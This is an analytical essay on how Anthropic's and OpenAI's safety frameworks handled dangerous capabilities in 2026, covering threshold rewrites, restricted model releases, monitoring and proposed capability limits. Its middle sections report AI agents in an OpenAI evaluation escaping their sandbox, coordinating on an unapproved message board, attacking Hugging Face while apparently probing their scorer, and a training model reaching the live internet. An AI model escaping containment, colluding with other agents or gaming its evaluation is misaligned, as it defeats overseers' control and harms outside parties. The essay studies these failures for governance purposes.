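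Anthropic maintained that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but it still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar document, arguing that Anthropic had identified the main risks from misaligned models and reduced them to acceptable levels. So Anthropic did much of what the threshold would have required.

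This was a reasonable way to handle the doubt, and more useful than arguing about whether a model resembles a junior employee. But it also shows that a "cannot rule out" rule depends heavily on what the developer accepts as ruling something out. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3, which has no general rule that a model counts as over a threshold until Anthropic shows otherwise.

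### Mythos Preview and the missing cyber threshold

Version 2.2 put cyber operations on a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation. The worry was that a model could significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of previously unknown software flaws or running large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic promised to consult experts, test its models, and consider giving different users different levels of access. It set no threshold, partly because the same skills might help defenders enough to make stronger safeguards unnecessary.

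Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has four thresholds:

- help for people with basic training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help for more capable groups in making novel ones
- AI systems with the access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely
- automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, with AI research as the only field tested for now

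Cyber operations are not among them, and the list of capabilities under investigation has been removed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, shortly before Mythos Preview appeared. According to the changelog, it clarified the research threshold, the use of internal feedback and Anthropic's freedom to pause development. Version 3.1 added no cyber threshold, so none applied to Mythos Preview.

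*Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an unofficial summary, lists cyber risks among those Anthropic considered for Mythos Preview, the first model it evaluated under version 3 of the policy. Anthropic then gave access only to selected partners for defensive security work, rather than releasing the model generally, because the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic wanted defenders to have time to fix the flaws first.

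This is the clearest case so far of a developer restricting a model without a formal threshold, but Anthropic did have a threat model. Cyberattacks are among the best-understood AI threats, and Anthropic had described this one in its policy the year before. It had not agreed on a level at which safeguards would begin or stated what those safeguards would be. OpenAI had done both by August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity.

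The decision therefore gives limited support to people who want to defend against harms no one has described. But it shows that a developer can recognise a danger and respond before it has agreed how to measure it. A developer that treated its thresholds as the limit of its responsibilities would have had no reason to hold Mythos Preview back.

### Mythos 5 and the wording of a threshold

In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

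Anthropic had rewritten that threshold two weeks earlier, on 26 May, in version 3.3 of the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new wording.

| | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.3 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps attackers | Substitutes for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |
| Who the attackers are | For example, moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs |
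| Which steps they complete | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Everything from designing the agent to deploying it |
| Point of comparison | None stated | The team would otherwise need one of a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds |
| Potential damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new threshold is harder to cross in that a model must now replace a rare expert, where significant help used to be enough, but easier in that the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of the change, Anthropic described it as a clarification and not a substantive revision. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the new wording better tracks the threat model of concern.

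Suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-funded team has a 2% chance of building such a weapon alone, 10% with a model's help, and 30% if it recruits a leading specialist. The model significantly helps the team, raising its chance of success by eight percentage points, to five times what it was. But the model doesn't cross the new threshold, because it hasn't replaced the specialist.

Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 is very close to the first row of the old test. Whether the model would have crossed the old threshold depends on how destructive the weapons could be, so the change of wording may not have altered the result. But it removed the part of the test that the statement most nearly met. Meta's 2025 framework had a similar problem, because it let Meta add a new barrier after a model had completed a scenario.

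There is still a good case for the new wording. "Significantly help" is vague, and almost any capable model helps a team of scientists with something. The new wording specifies the obstacle that has kept such weapons rare, and the test is whether the model removes it. Experts can argue about that more productively than about how much help is significant. The new wording also uses 2023's best AI models as a fixed baseline.

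If Mythos 5 had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. It would also have had to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to them early. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter and call for a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

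The CB-2 threshold required none of these safeguards because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed it. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold still applied, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do. The existing protections therefore continued, but Anthropic's finding of significant uplift didn't oblige it to add those it had designed for better-resourced attackers.

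### Risks outside the list in version 3

Version 3 relies much more on published arguments than on fixed safeguards. Anthropic found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid", so it now describes the kind of case a developer should make. It also separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the industry should do, because a developer that paused alone might only let less careful developers set the pace.

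Unlisted risks belong mainly in the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Anthropic must explain there how it decides which catastrophic risks to assess, and it must cover at least the four listed thresholds. For every threat model it includes, it must analyse the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If Anthropic adds a new threat, it has to discuss that threat openly, but the policy doesn't say what protections must follow.

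Two of the listed thresholds are also broad enough to cover some harms that nobody has described. The sabotage threshold, which later versions call misalignment in high-stakes settings, specifies a system's access and abilities but not what catastrophe could follow. This resembles Meta's treatment of loss of control. Anthropic justifies the research threshold by saying that faster AI progress could bring about all the other listed threats "(and more)" very quickly.

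For anything else, Anthropic relies on its own discretion. Since version 3.1, the policy has said that the company would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to improve safety even where its specific commitments don't apply. Its commitments to delay are much narrower. Anthropic promises to delay as needed when it has a significant lead with a highly capable model, or when all its relevant competitors can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained and Anthropic can't yet do the same. "Highly capable" means over the automated research threshold, so neither promise would cover a model that was dangerous only in some other way.

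### What discretion is worth

The case for discretion is that models can gain dangerous capabilities before a framework sets thresholds for them. Anthropic had cyber operations on its investigation list by May 2025 but still had no threshold for them 11 months later, when it had Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release widely. Anthropic could respond to what it found in the model without first settling on a test score. It could also choose a response that suited the problem, since giving defenders early access makes sense for software flaws but much less sense for biological weapons.

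However, the policy would also have allowed the opposite decision. Suppose two developers adopt version 3.1 word for word and train identical models with strong cyber abilities. If one limits access and the other releases the model to everyone, both have complied as long as they publish the required analyses. Customers couldn't have predicted either decision from the policy, and critics couldn't show that either developer had broken a promise.

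Anthropic's internal checks do little about this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decisions. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the reviewers check whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good. An external review of a Risk Report is mandatory only if the report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that advises on the policy, asks for one. Anthropic shares full reports with at least 200 employees, who could object to a bad decision but can't overrule it.

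Formal thresholds aren't legally binding. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post from May 2025, pointed out that such policies were voluntary. Anthropic can also rewrite a threshold with its board's approval, as it did shortly before the Mythos 5 assessment. But it has to publish the new wording and record the change, so outsiders can compare the two versions and ask why it changed. When a company decides not to restrict a model without using a formal threshold, outsiders may have nothing to compare.

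This makes the Mythos Preview decision better evidence of Anthropic's judgement in April 2026 than of its policy. People who trust that judgement have some reason to be reassured. The decision is weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a competitor were about to release a similar model and a delay would be expensive, which is when a commitment made in advance matters most.

Anthropic could have been more predictable while keeping most of the flexibility. In 2025 its policy already described dangerous cyber abilities, named tiered access as a possible response, and included a rule for models Anthropic couldn't clear. Anthropic could have combined these into a provisional threshold. If it couldn't rule out that a model had these abilities, it would limit access until it finished its assessment. The best objection is that early thresholds can be wrong, as Anthropic found with autonomous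 replication. However, it withdrew that threshold after a year and publicly explained why.

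## The Hugging Face break-in tested OpenAI's threat models

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what its tests had shown. Three months later, in July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out what one of its unreleased models could do only after the break-in. The company had described a very similar danger in its Preparedness Framework 15 months earlier, so the incident is a good test of how much protection a written threat model provides.

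### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards to allow full testing. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to target.

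METR investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. If that is right, the agents attacked a company without any criminal directing them.

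According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that agents in its own evaluation had probably been responsible.

The damage was far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The incident is still serious because agents that can leave a test environment unnoticed could do so with a much more harmful goal.

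### What OpenAI had already written down

OpenAI's entry for "High" cyber capability is mostly about people using a model to carry out more attacks. But in the same entry, OpenAI also worried that if a model with long-range autonomy could bypass sandboxing (running software in an isolated environment) or monitoring, OpenAI might be unable to track and mitigate "all other risks". In the "Critical" entry, it listed its own infrastructure among the things a model might hack.

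Outsiders had given similar warnings. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argued that agents used inside a company might sabotage research or copy their own weights out of its systems, and that this could happen even during training. Testing a model before its release does not catch such behaviour. METR pointed out that people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must have strong security long before anyone deploys the results, and wanted the same requirement for developers of powerful AI.

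Neither OpenAI nor METR had described hundreds of agents working together to attack an outside company in order to understand a scorer. A rule that required a detailed threat scenario, with an actor, a target and a motive, would probably have missed this attack. OpenAI's looser rule required only a causal pathway to severe harm, and the pathway OpenAI wrote down fits the July incident well.

### Safeguards that began at deployment

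OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" in cybersecurity. If it had given the escaped model the same rating, the framework would have required these safeguards:

| Safeguard | When OpenAI required it | Did it apply to the July test? |
|---|---|---|
| Security controls | During development | Yes |
| Protection against misuse by people | Before external deployment | No |
| Protection against a misaligned model | For large-scale internal deployment | Doubtful, because this was an evaluation |

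Running 1,200 agents is large-scale, but a test isn't usually called a deployment. Under the framework, the protections against misalignment also come after the test that shows whether the model needs them.

OpenAI's testing method makes this order riskier. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, the testers use the most capable settings, the best available tools, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. This is sensible, because refusals would make the model's abilities harder to measure. But it means the testers make a model as dangerous as they can before they know how dangerous that is.

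A developer could avoid the problem by protecting each test against the worst result it might plausibly produce. It wouldn't need a scenario, but it would need a good upper estimate of the model's abilities. OpenAI didn't have one in July. Constantin reports that nobody was monitoring the escaped model because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities.

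Long-range autonomy was only a Research Category, so it had no threshold of its own. Making it a Tracked Category might not have helped prevent the incident. The framework already called for a report on misalignment safeguards once a model was "High" in cybersecurity, but OpenAI writes such reports about a given deployment. A new threshold that also applied only at deployment would have given the evaluation no more protection.

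### Imagination, ranking and containment

OpenAI's imagination did reasonably well. It had foreseen that an autonomous model might escape a sandbox, even if it had not foreseen the details.

OpenAI did much worse at ranking the danger. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by earning rewards for its results. It considered these the highest-risk activities because they can combine an advanced model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. It did not monitor all other uses of models with tools.

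An isolated evaluation presumably looked safer because the agents weren't supposed to reach any of those systems. But that assumes the isolation will hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents break out of 2% of evaluations and that monitoring misses 10% of the breakouts. With both safeguards, agents escape unnoticed in 0.2% of evaluations:

0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

If the developer skips the monitoring because it trusts the isolation, the figure is 2%, ten times as high. The real benefit of monitoring is probably smaller, since a model clever enough to defeat the isolation may also be better at hiding from a monitor. Even so, having one safeguard is a poor reason to leave out another that is needed in case the first fails.

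The agents also got past the controls OpenAI had set up to contain them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman had praised the 2025 version for covering misalignment during internal deployment, but thought its proposed safeguards against it were inadequate. The incident supports his general worry, but it can't show whether those safeguards would have worked, because OpenAI may not have been required to use them.

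Some evidence suggests that better monitoring would have stopped the attack. OpenAI later replayed the July records through its new monitoring system, as Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. On that timetable, staff would have stopped the agents more than 29 hours before the breach.

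A replay makes a monitoring system look better than it is, because the people who built the system already knew about the incident. An incident on 20 September was a fairer test. A model in training exploited a network configuration error and reached the live internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The isolation had failed again, in a different way, but this time OpenAI noticed during the run.

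So ranking seems to have been the most important failure. OpenAI knew about the danger and could build a monitor that detected it, but had decided this kind of work didn't need one.

### What the incident shows about naming threats

The break-in is a weaker argument against requiring a named threat than it first appears, because OpenAI had already described how an escape could lead to severe harm and had a threshold for cybersecurity. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, the incident belongs in a row that was already on the list, so it is little evidence about how much harm lies in the "other" row.

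A defender of the requirement could go further and say that OpenAI should have taken its own threat model more seriously. A more complete threat model would have included the places where an escape might happen. The obvious ones are wherever a model with hacking skills has tools and something to escape from, and an evaluation of hacking skills is high on that list.

This is a good reply, but it requires a very thorough threat model. OpenAI had cybersecurity on its list, but its safeguards still left a gap because it had tied its protections against misalignment to deployment. To close that gap, someone had to notice that a known danger could arise in a place the safeguards didn't cover, which is easier to miss the more places a model works in.

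The incident therefore gives critics of the requirement some support, because monitoring every tool-using model would have covered the evaluation without anyone having to rank it correctly. But it doesn't show that a broader trigger would have been enough by itself. Even with a threshold for long-range autonomy that didn't depend on a threat model, OpenAI would have had to decide whether the safeguards applied during tests.

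The break-in is also only one incident at one company, though there may be many more like it. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the allegation holds up, it would be useful to know how many of the 80 fit a threat model that OpenAI had already written.

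### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's written threshold worked better a few weeks later. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in its upcoming model Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, based on several days of internal evaluations and expert judgement.

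OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra could do either. The framework calls for extra safeguards during development even when OpenAI only forecasts that a model will reach "Critical".

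OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

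This is what supporters of named threats hope for. OpenAI had agreed in advance what to look for and roughly what to do about it, so it could act within a day of reaching its conclusion and before anyone had used Astra to cause harm. The July incident had probably also made its leaders more willing to act, so the threshold was probably not the only reason for the quick response.

OpenAI's compliance with its own rule is also debatable. The framework says OpenAI will halt further development of a "Critical" model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a "Critical" standard. OpenAI halted only the Astra work that fell short of its new August requirements. If those requirements were the standard, as OpenAI could argue, then it was writing the standard while deciding which work could continue, and outsiders had no earlier version to compare it with.

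### Which changes need a scenario

Immediately after the July incident, OpenAI paused all research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed the affected work case by case. Over the next four months it made longer-lasting changes, which depend on threat models to very different degrees.

| Change | What brings it into effect | Does it need a threat model? |
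|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools (August) | The model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| Monitoring of all other use of Astra with tools (August) | Possible "Critical" cyber capability | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| The strictest security for research work (August) | The work involves Astra, a cyber model or a cyber task | Yes, for cyberattacks |
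| Structured safety documentation (proposed in September) | Any frontier reinforcement learning run | Partly |
| A Model Spec based on five values (October) | None; it covers OpenAI's models generally | No |
| Training environments with no live internet access (described in November) | The model is a frontier model in training | No |

The monitoring rule for models at or above Sol's level is close to a general capability trigger, because it depends on how capable the model is and whether it uses tools, and OpenAI doesn't have to say what harm it expects. OpenAI didn't explain how it would decide whether a new model had reached Sol's level, which could matter for a model that is better than Sol at some things and worse at others.

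The monitors use detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These categories are broad enough to catch many attacks that nobody has described, but the monitors might miss a model that persuaded its overseers to make a bad decision.

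General protection of this kind takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) of the work being monitored. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 units of inference compute on work with tools, including 600 on work it ranks as high-risk. Monitoring only the high-risk work would take 120 units, and monitoring everything would take 200. The extra 80 units would protect the developer if it had ranked the work wrongly, as OpenAI did in July.

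OpenAI proposed the documentation rule in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's stated aspiration is for this documentation to amount to a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The requirement doesn't depend on a threshold, but the documentation can only cover risks that somebody has thought of, so a well-argued safety case could still omit an important danger.

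The new Model Spec instead aims to change how the model behaves when no rule fits. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI wants models to apply human values in unfamiliar situations. In principle, this could prevent harms that nobody has listed. OpenAI admits that its current models don't yet fully reflect the document, so for now it mostly describes a goal.

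By November, OpenAI was presenting its protections as layers, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes four: alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, says OpenAI learned from July that it can't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. After the September escape, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

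Layered defenses work well against unforeseen attacks, because one layer may stop an attack that gets through another. An emergency stop covers an especially wide range of attacks, since the person using it only needs to know that something is wrong. But someone has to notice the problem in time, so the stop depends on good monitoring.

### Outside assessors

OpenAI has also brought in outsiders to look for failures it "may not have anticipated". Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. This partly restores the search for unknown unknowns that OpenAI dropped from its framework in 2025, and outsiders may be better placed to do it.

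Most of the assignments, however, start from a known concern. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether hard tests can elicit this behaviour, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has the most open-ended assignment, finding what is missing from OpenAI's own alignment evaluations.

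Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access, but the agreements give assessors only what OpenAI thinks each evaluation needs. This matters more for unknown dangers than for known ones, because an assessor looking for something nobody has thought of doesn't know which records to request.

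### The rewrite that OpenAI has not published

OpenAI said on 18 August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the Preparedness Framework, and that it would revise the framework to bring the new safeguards together. It does not appear to have published the revision by late November 2026. When it rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September, it still linked to the April 2025 framework, and at the end of September it was still working on a framework to codify its training practices.

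In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached "Critical". It seems not to have done so, although it had announced many of the safeguards separately by then. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May 2026, covers models under the EU's AI Act and relies on legal compute thresholds. In it, OpenAI says it will keep using the Preparedness Framework to define its own approach to the most serious risks.

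The five criteria for tracking a capability, including a causal pathway to severe harm, therefore formally remain in force. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication are still Research Categories. OpenAI has also adopted several safeguards that don't depend on the criteria. A developer can use both, but outsiders can hold OpenAI to the broader safeguards only as far as its blog posts commit it to them. If the rewrite adds monitoring and containment but keeps the five criteria, some protection will apply before anyone has named a threat, though OpenAI will still need a named threat before it sets a threshold.

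## In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits tied to general capability

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders argued for an industry-wide limit that does not require a causal pathway to severe harm, although the company's own framework still required one. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, made the proposal on 22 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, took it up on 30 November, a few hours after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own plan. All four want rising general capability to be sufficient reason to slow a developer down, even if no one can describe how it would lead to disaster.

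### What perplexity measures

Pachocki wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model works through a text one token at a time, and before each token it gives every possible next token a probability. If p₁ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ to the one that came second, and so on through N tokens, then

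log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, so the log-perplexity is −ln(0.1)/3, or about 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. On average, the model was about as unsure as someone guessing between slightly more than two equally likely options. Lower scores are better, and a model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0.

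Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, aims to reduce log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. He published years of OpenAI's internal scores to show how abilities appeared as log-perplexity fell. The table shows the scores reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, converted to perplexity using natural logarithms.

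| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI saw, or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.23 | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | Answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further abilities that nobody can yet name |

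These small differences compound over a long text. A model at 0.76 gives the correct 100-token passage about 3.3 million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does, because e^(100 × 0.15) ≈ 3.3 million.

### A limit without a scenario

Pachocki's main reason for a limit is that OpenAI did not see these abilities coming. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.7, doesn't know what they will be, and admits that OpenAI "may not be testing for them today". He also thinks AI could set off a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Monitoring probably wouldn't keep pace, and he expects current methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well as models get better at recognising tests.

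Pachocki therefore wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his one example of such a milestone, "a successor to CoT monitors". Chain-of-thought (CoT) monitors look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

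This is an argument from unknown unknowns, made by the chief scientist of a company that removed that category from its framework in 2025.

Altman and Brockman go further in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay for OpenAI. They propose limiting how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also propose that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and that the test for the earliest threshold should be whether people can still monitor the models. They justify the limits by arguing that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

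That names a danger, the loss of human control, but gives no scenario. Altman and Brockman don't say who or what would cause it, by what steps, or what harm people would suffer. The danger as described would have trouble meeting OpenAI's own criteria for a Tracked Category, because it has no causal pathway and the proposed measure isn't closely tied to a harm. Pachocki concedes that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about.

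The mention of perfect alignment is puzzling, because a perfectly aligned system would presumably let people correct it, and a defender of named threats could say that the danger vanishes by definition. The argument is stronger if it rests on the difficulty of checking alignment. If people can't understand a system, they can't confirm that it is aligned, so they have to decide how far to trust it before they know. This version doesn't require a threat scenario either, and it explains why Altman and Brockman would start with monitoring.

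### Amodei's waiting period

By contrast, Amodei (2026) began with a fairly specific threat. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he imagined a swarm of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face break-in but more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

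*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law much broader than a defence against botnets. Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The last two come closest to a general capability trigger.

The speed limit would bar a developer from using a much more capable new model to advance later frontier models for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It would keep the cycle of models helping to build their successors from running out of control, and give people time to study each model before it does so.

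If each model has to help build the next one, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however quickly the work goes, and a 60-day wait allows about six. This cap doesn't require anyone to predict what the models would do. But developers could keep using the previous model during the wait, and the cap's effect depends heavily on how "much more capable" is defined. If the law defined it as an improvement of 20% on some index, a developer could make two improvements of 15%, gain 32% in total, and never have to wait.

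Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for every new model that advances the frontier, which avoids that loophole but allows 26 generations a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude will follow once self-improvement takes off. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, compared with about 18 months for six 90-day waits.

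Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and a "first small step". Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident prompted the delay. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap is a good reason to want a law that binds everyone. It also suggests that 14 days is roughly what one company thinks it can manage alone, so we can't infer much from it about how long people need to understand a new model.

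### Agreement between developers, or law

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power for pacing the frontier as a whole. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that an agency would set the thresholds and could block the training or deployment of a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei does not give values for the thresholds.

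| | OpenAI's limits | Amodei's waiting period | Amodei's capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Perplexity together with other evaluations | A much more capable new model | A level that an agency would choose |
| What has to wait | Development past the limit | Use of the model to improve later frontier models | Training or deployment |
| Evidence needed to go on | Progress in monitoring, and sufficient safeguards | None once the time is up, unless the agency extends it | Safety improvements that match the gain in capability |
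| Who decides | Developers, by agreement | Lawmakers, with an agency able to extend the wait | The agency |

Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But as Diario TI points out in its comparison of the two plans, they give governments no specific role in the shared standards. They also don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the agreement.

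The main problem with a voluntary limit is that each developer gains by ignoring it while the others comply. OpenAI says it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September hurt its competitive position. An agreement among competitors to hold back products may also break competition law. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei thinks governments may need to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

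A law deals with the incentive to cheat but depends on a competent regulator. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects the largest companies to write the rules, because they can afford the most lawyers. Amodei's proposed exemption for smaller developers would spare them the burden of compliance but wouldn't stop the large ones from shaping the thresholds.

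### The compute thresholds already in law

Lawmakers had already tied duties to a general measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as having "high-impact capabilities", and so as posing systemic risk, unless its provider can show otherwise. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Crossing either threshold brings duties to manage or report risks, but doesn't by itself stop a developer from training or releasing the model.

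Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) by the number of training tokens, then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European threshold. Training it on twice as much data would take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold.

Compute has a great advantage: a developer can make this estimate before training starts, before any dangerous model exists, and without anyone having to agree on a test. Its weakness is that it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do, and the relation between the two keeps changing. Suppose, hypothetically, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. If a model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train, an equally dangerous one would need only 5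 × 10²⁵ two years later, which is below California's threshold.

Some people who doubt that perplexity is the right measure still prefer it to compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking for himself, thinks much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. Perplexity reflects such gains when they improve pretraining. A compute limit also doesn't account for what a model knows or whom it serves, so a huge model that only translates novels would exceed it. Raman and colleagues suggest that regulators use compute only to find models that deserve a closer look. That seems about right, because a false alarm would then lead to an evaluation rather than a ban.

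Compute's main advantage is that a developer can estimate it before training, and perplexity may share some of that advantage. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described using much smaller training runs to predict the model's final loss, which determines perplexity. If such forecasts remain reliable, a developer could tell before training that a planned model would cross a perplexity limit.

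### Whether perplexity can support a limit

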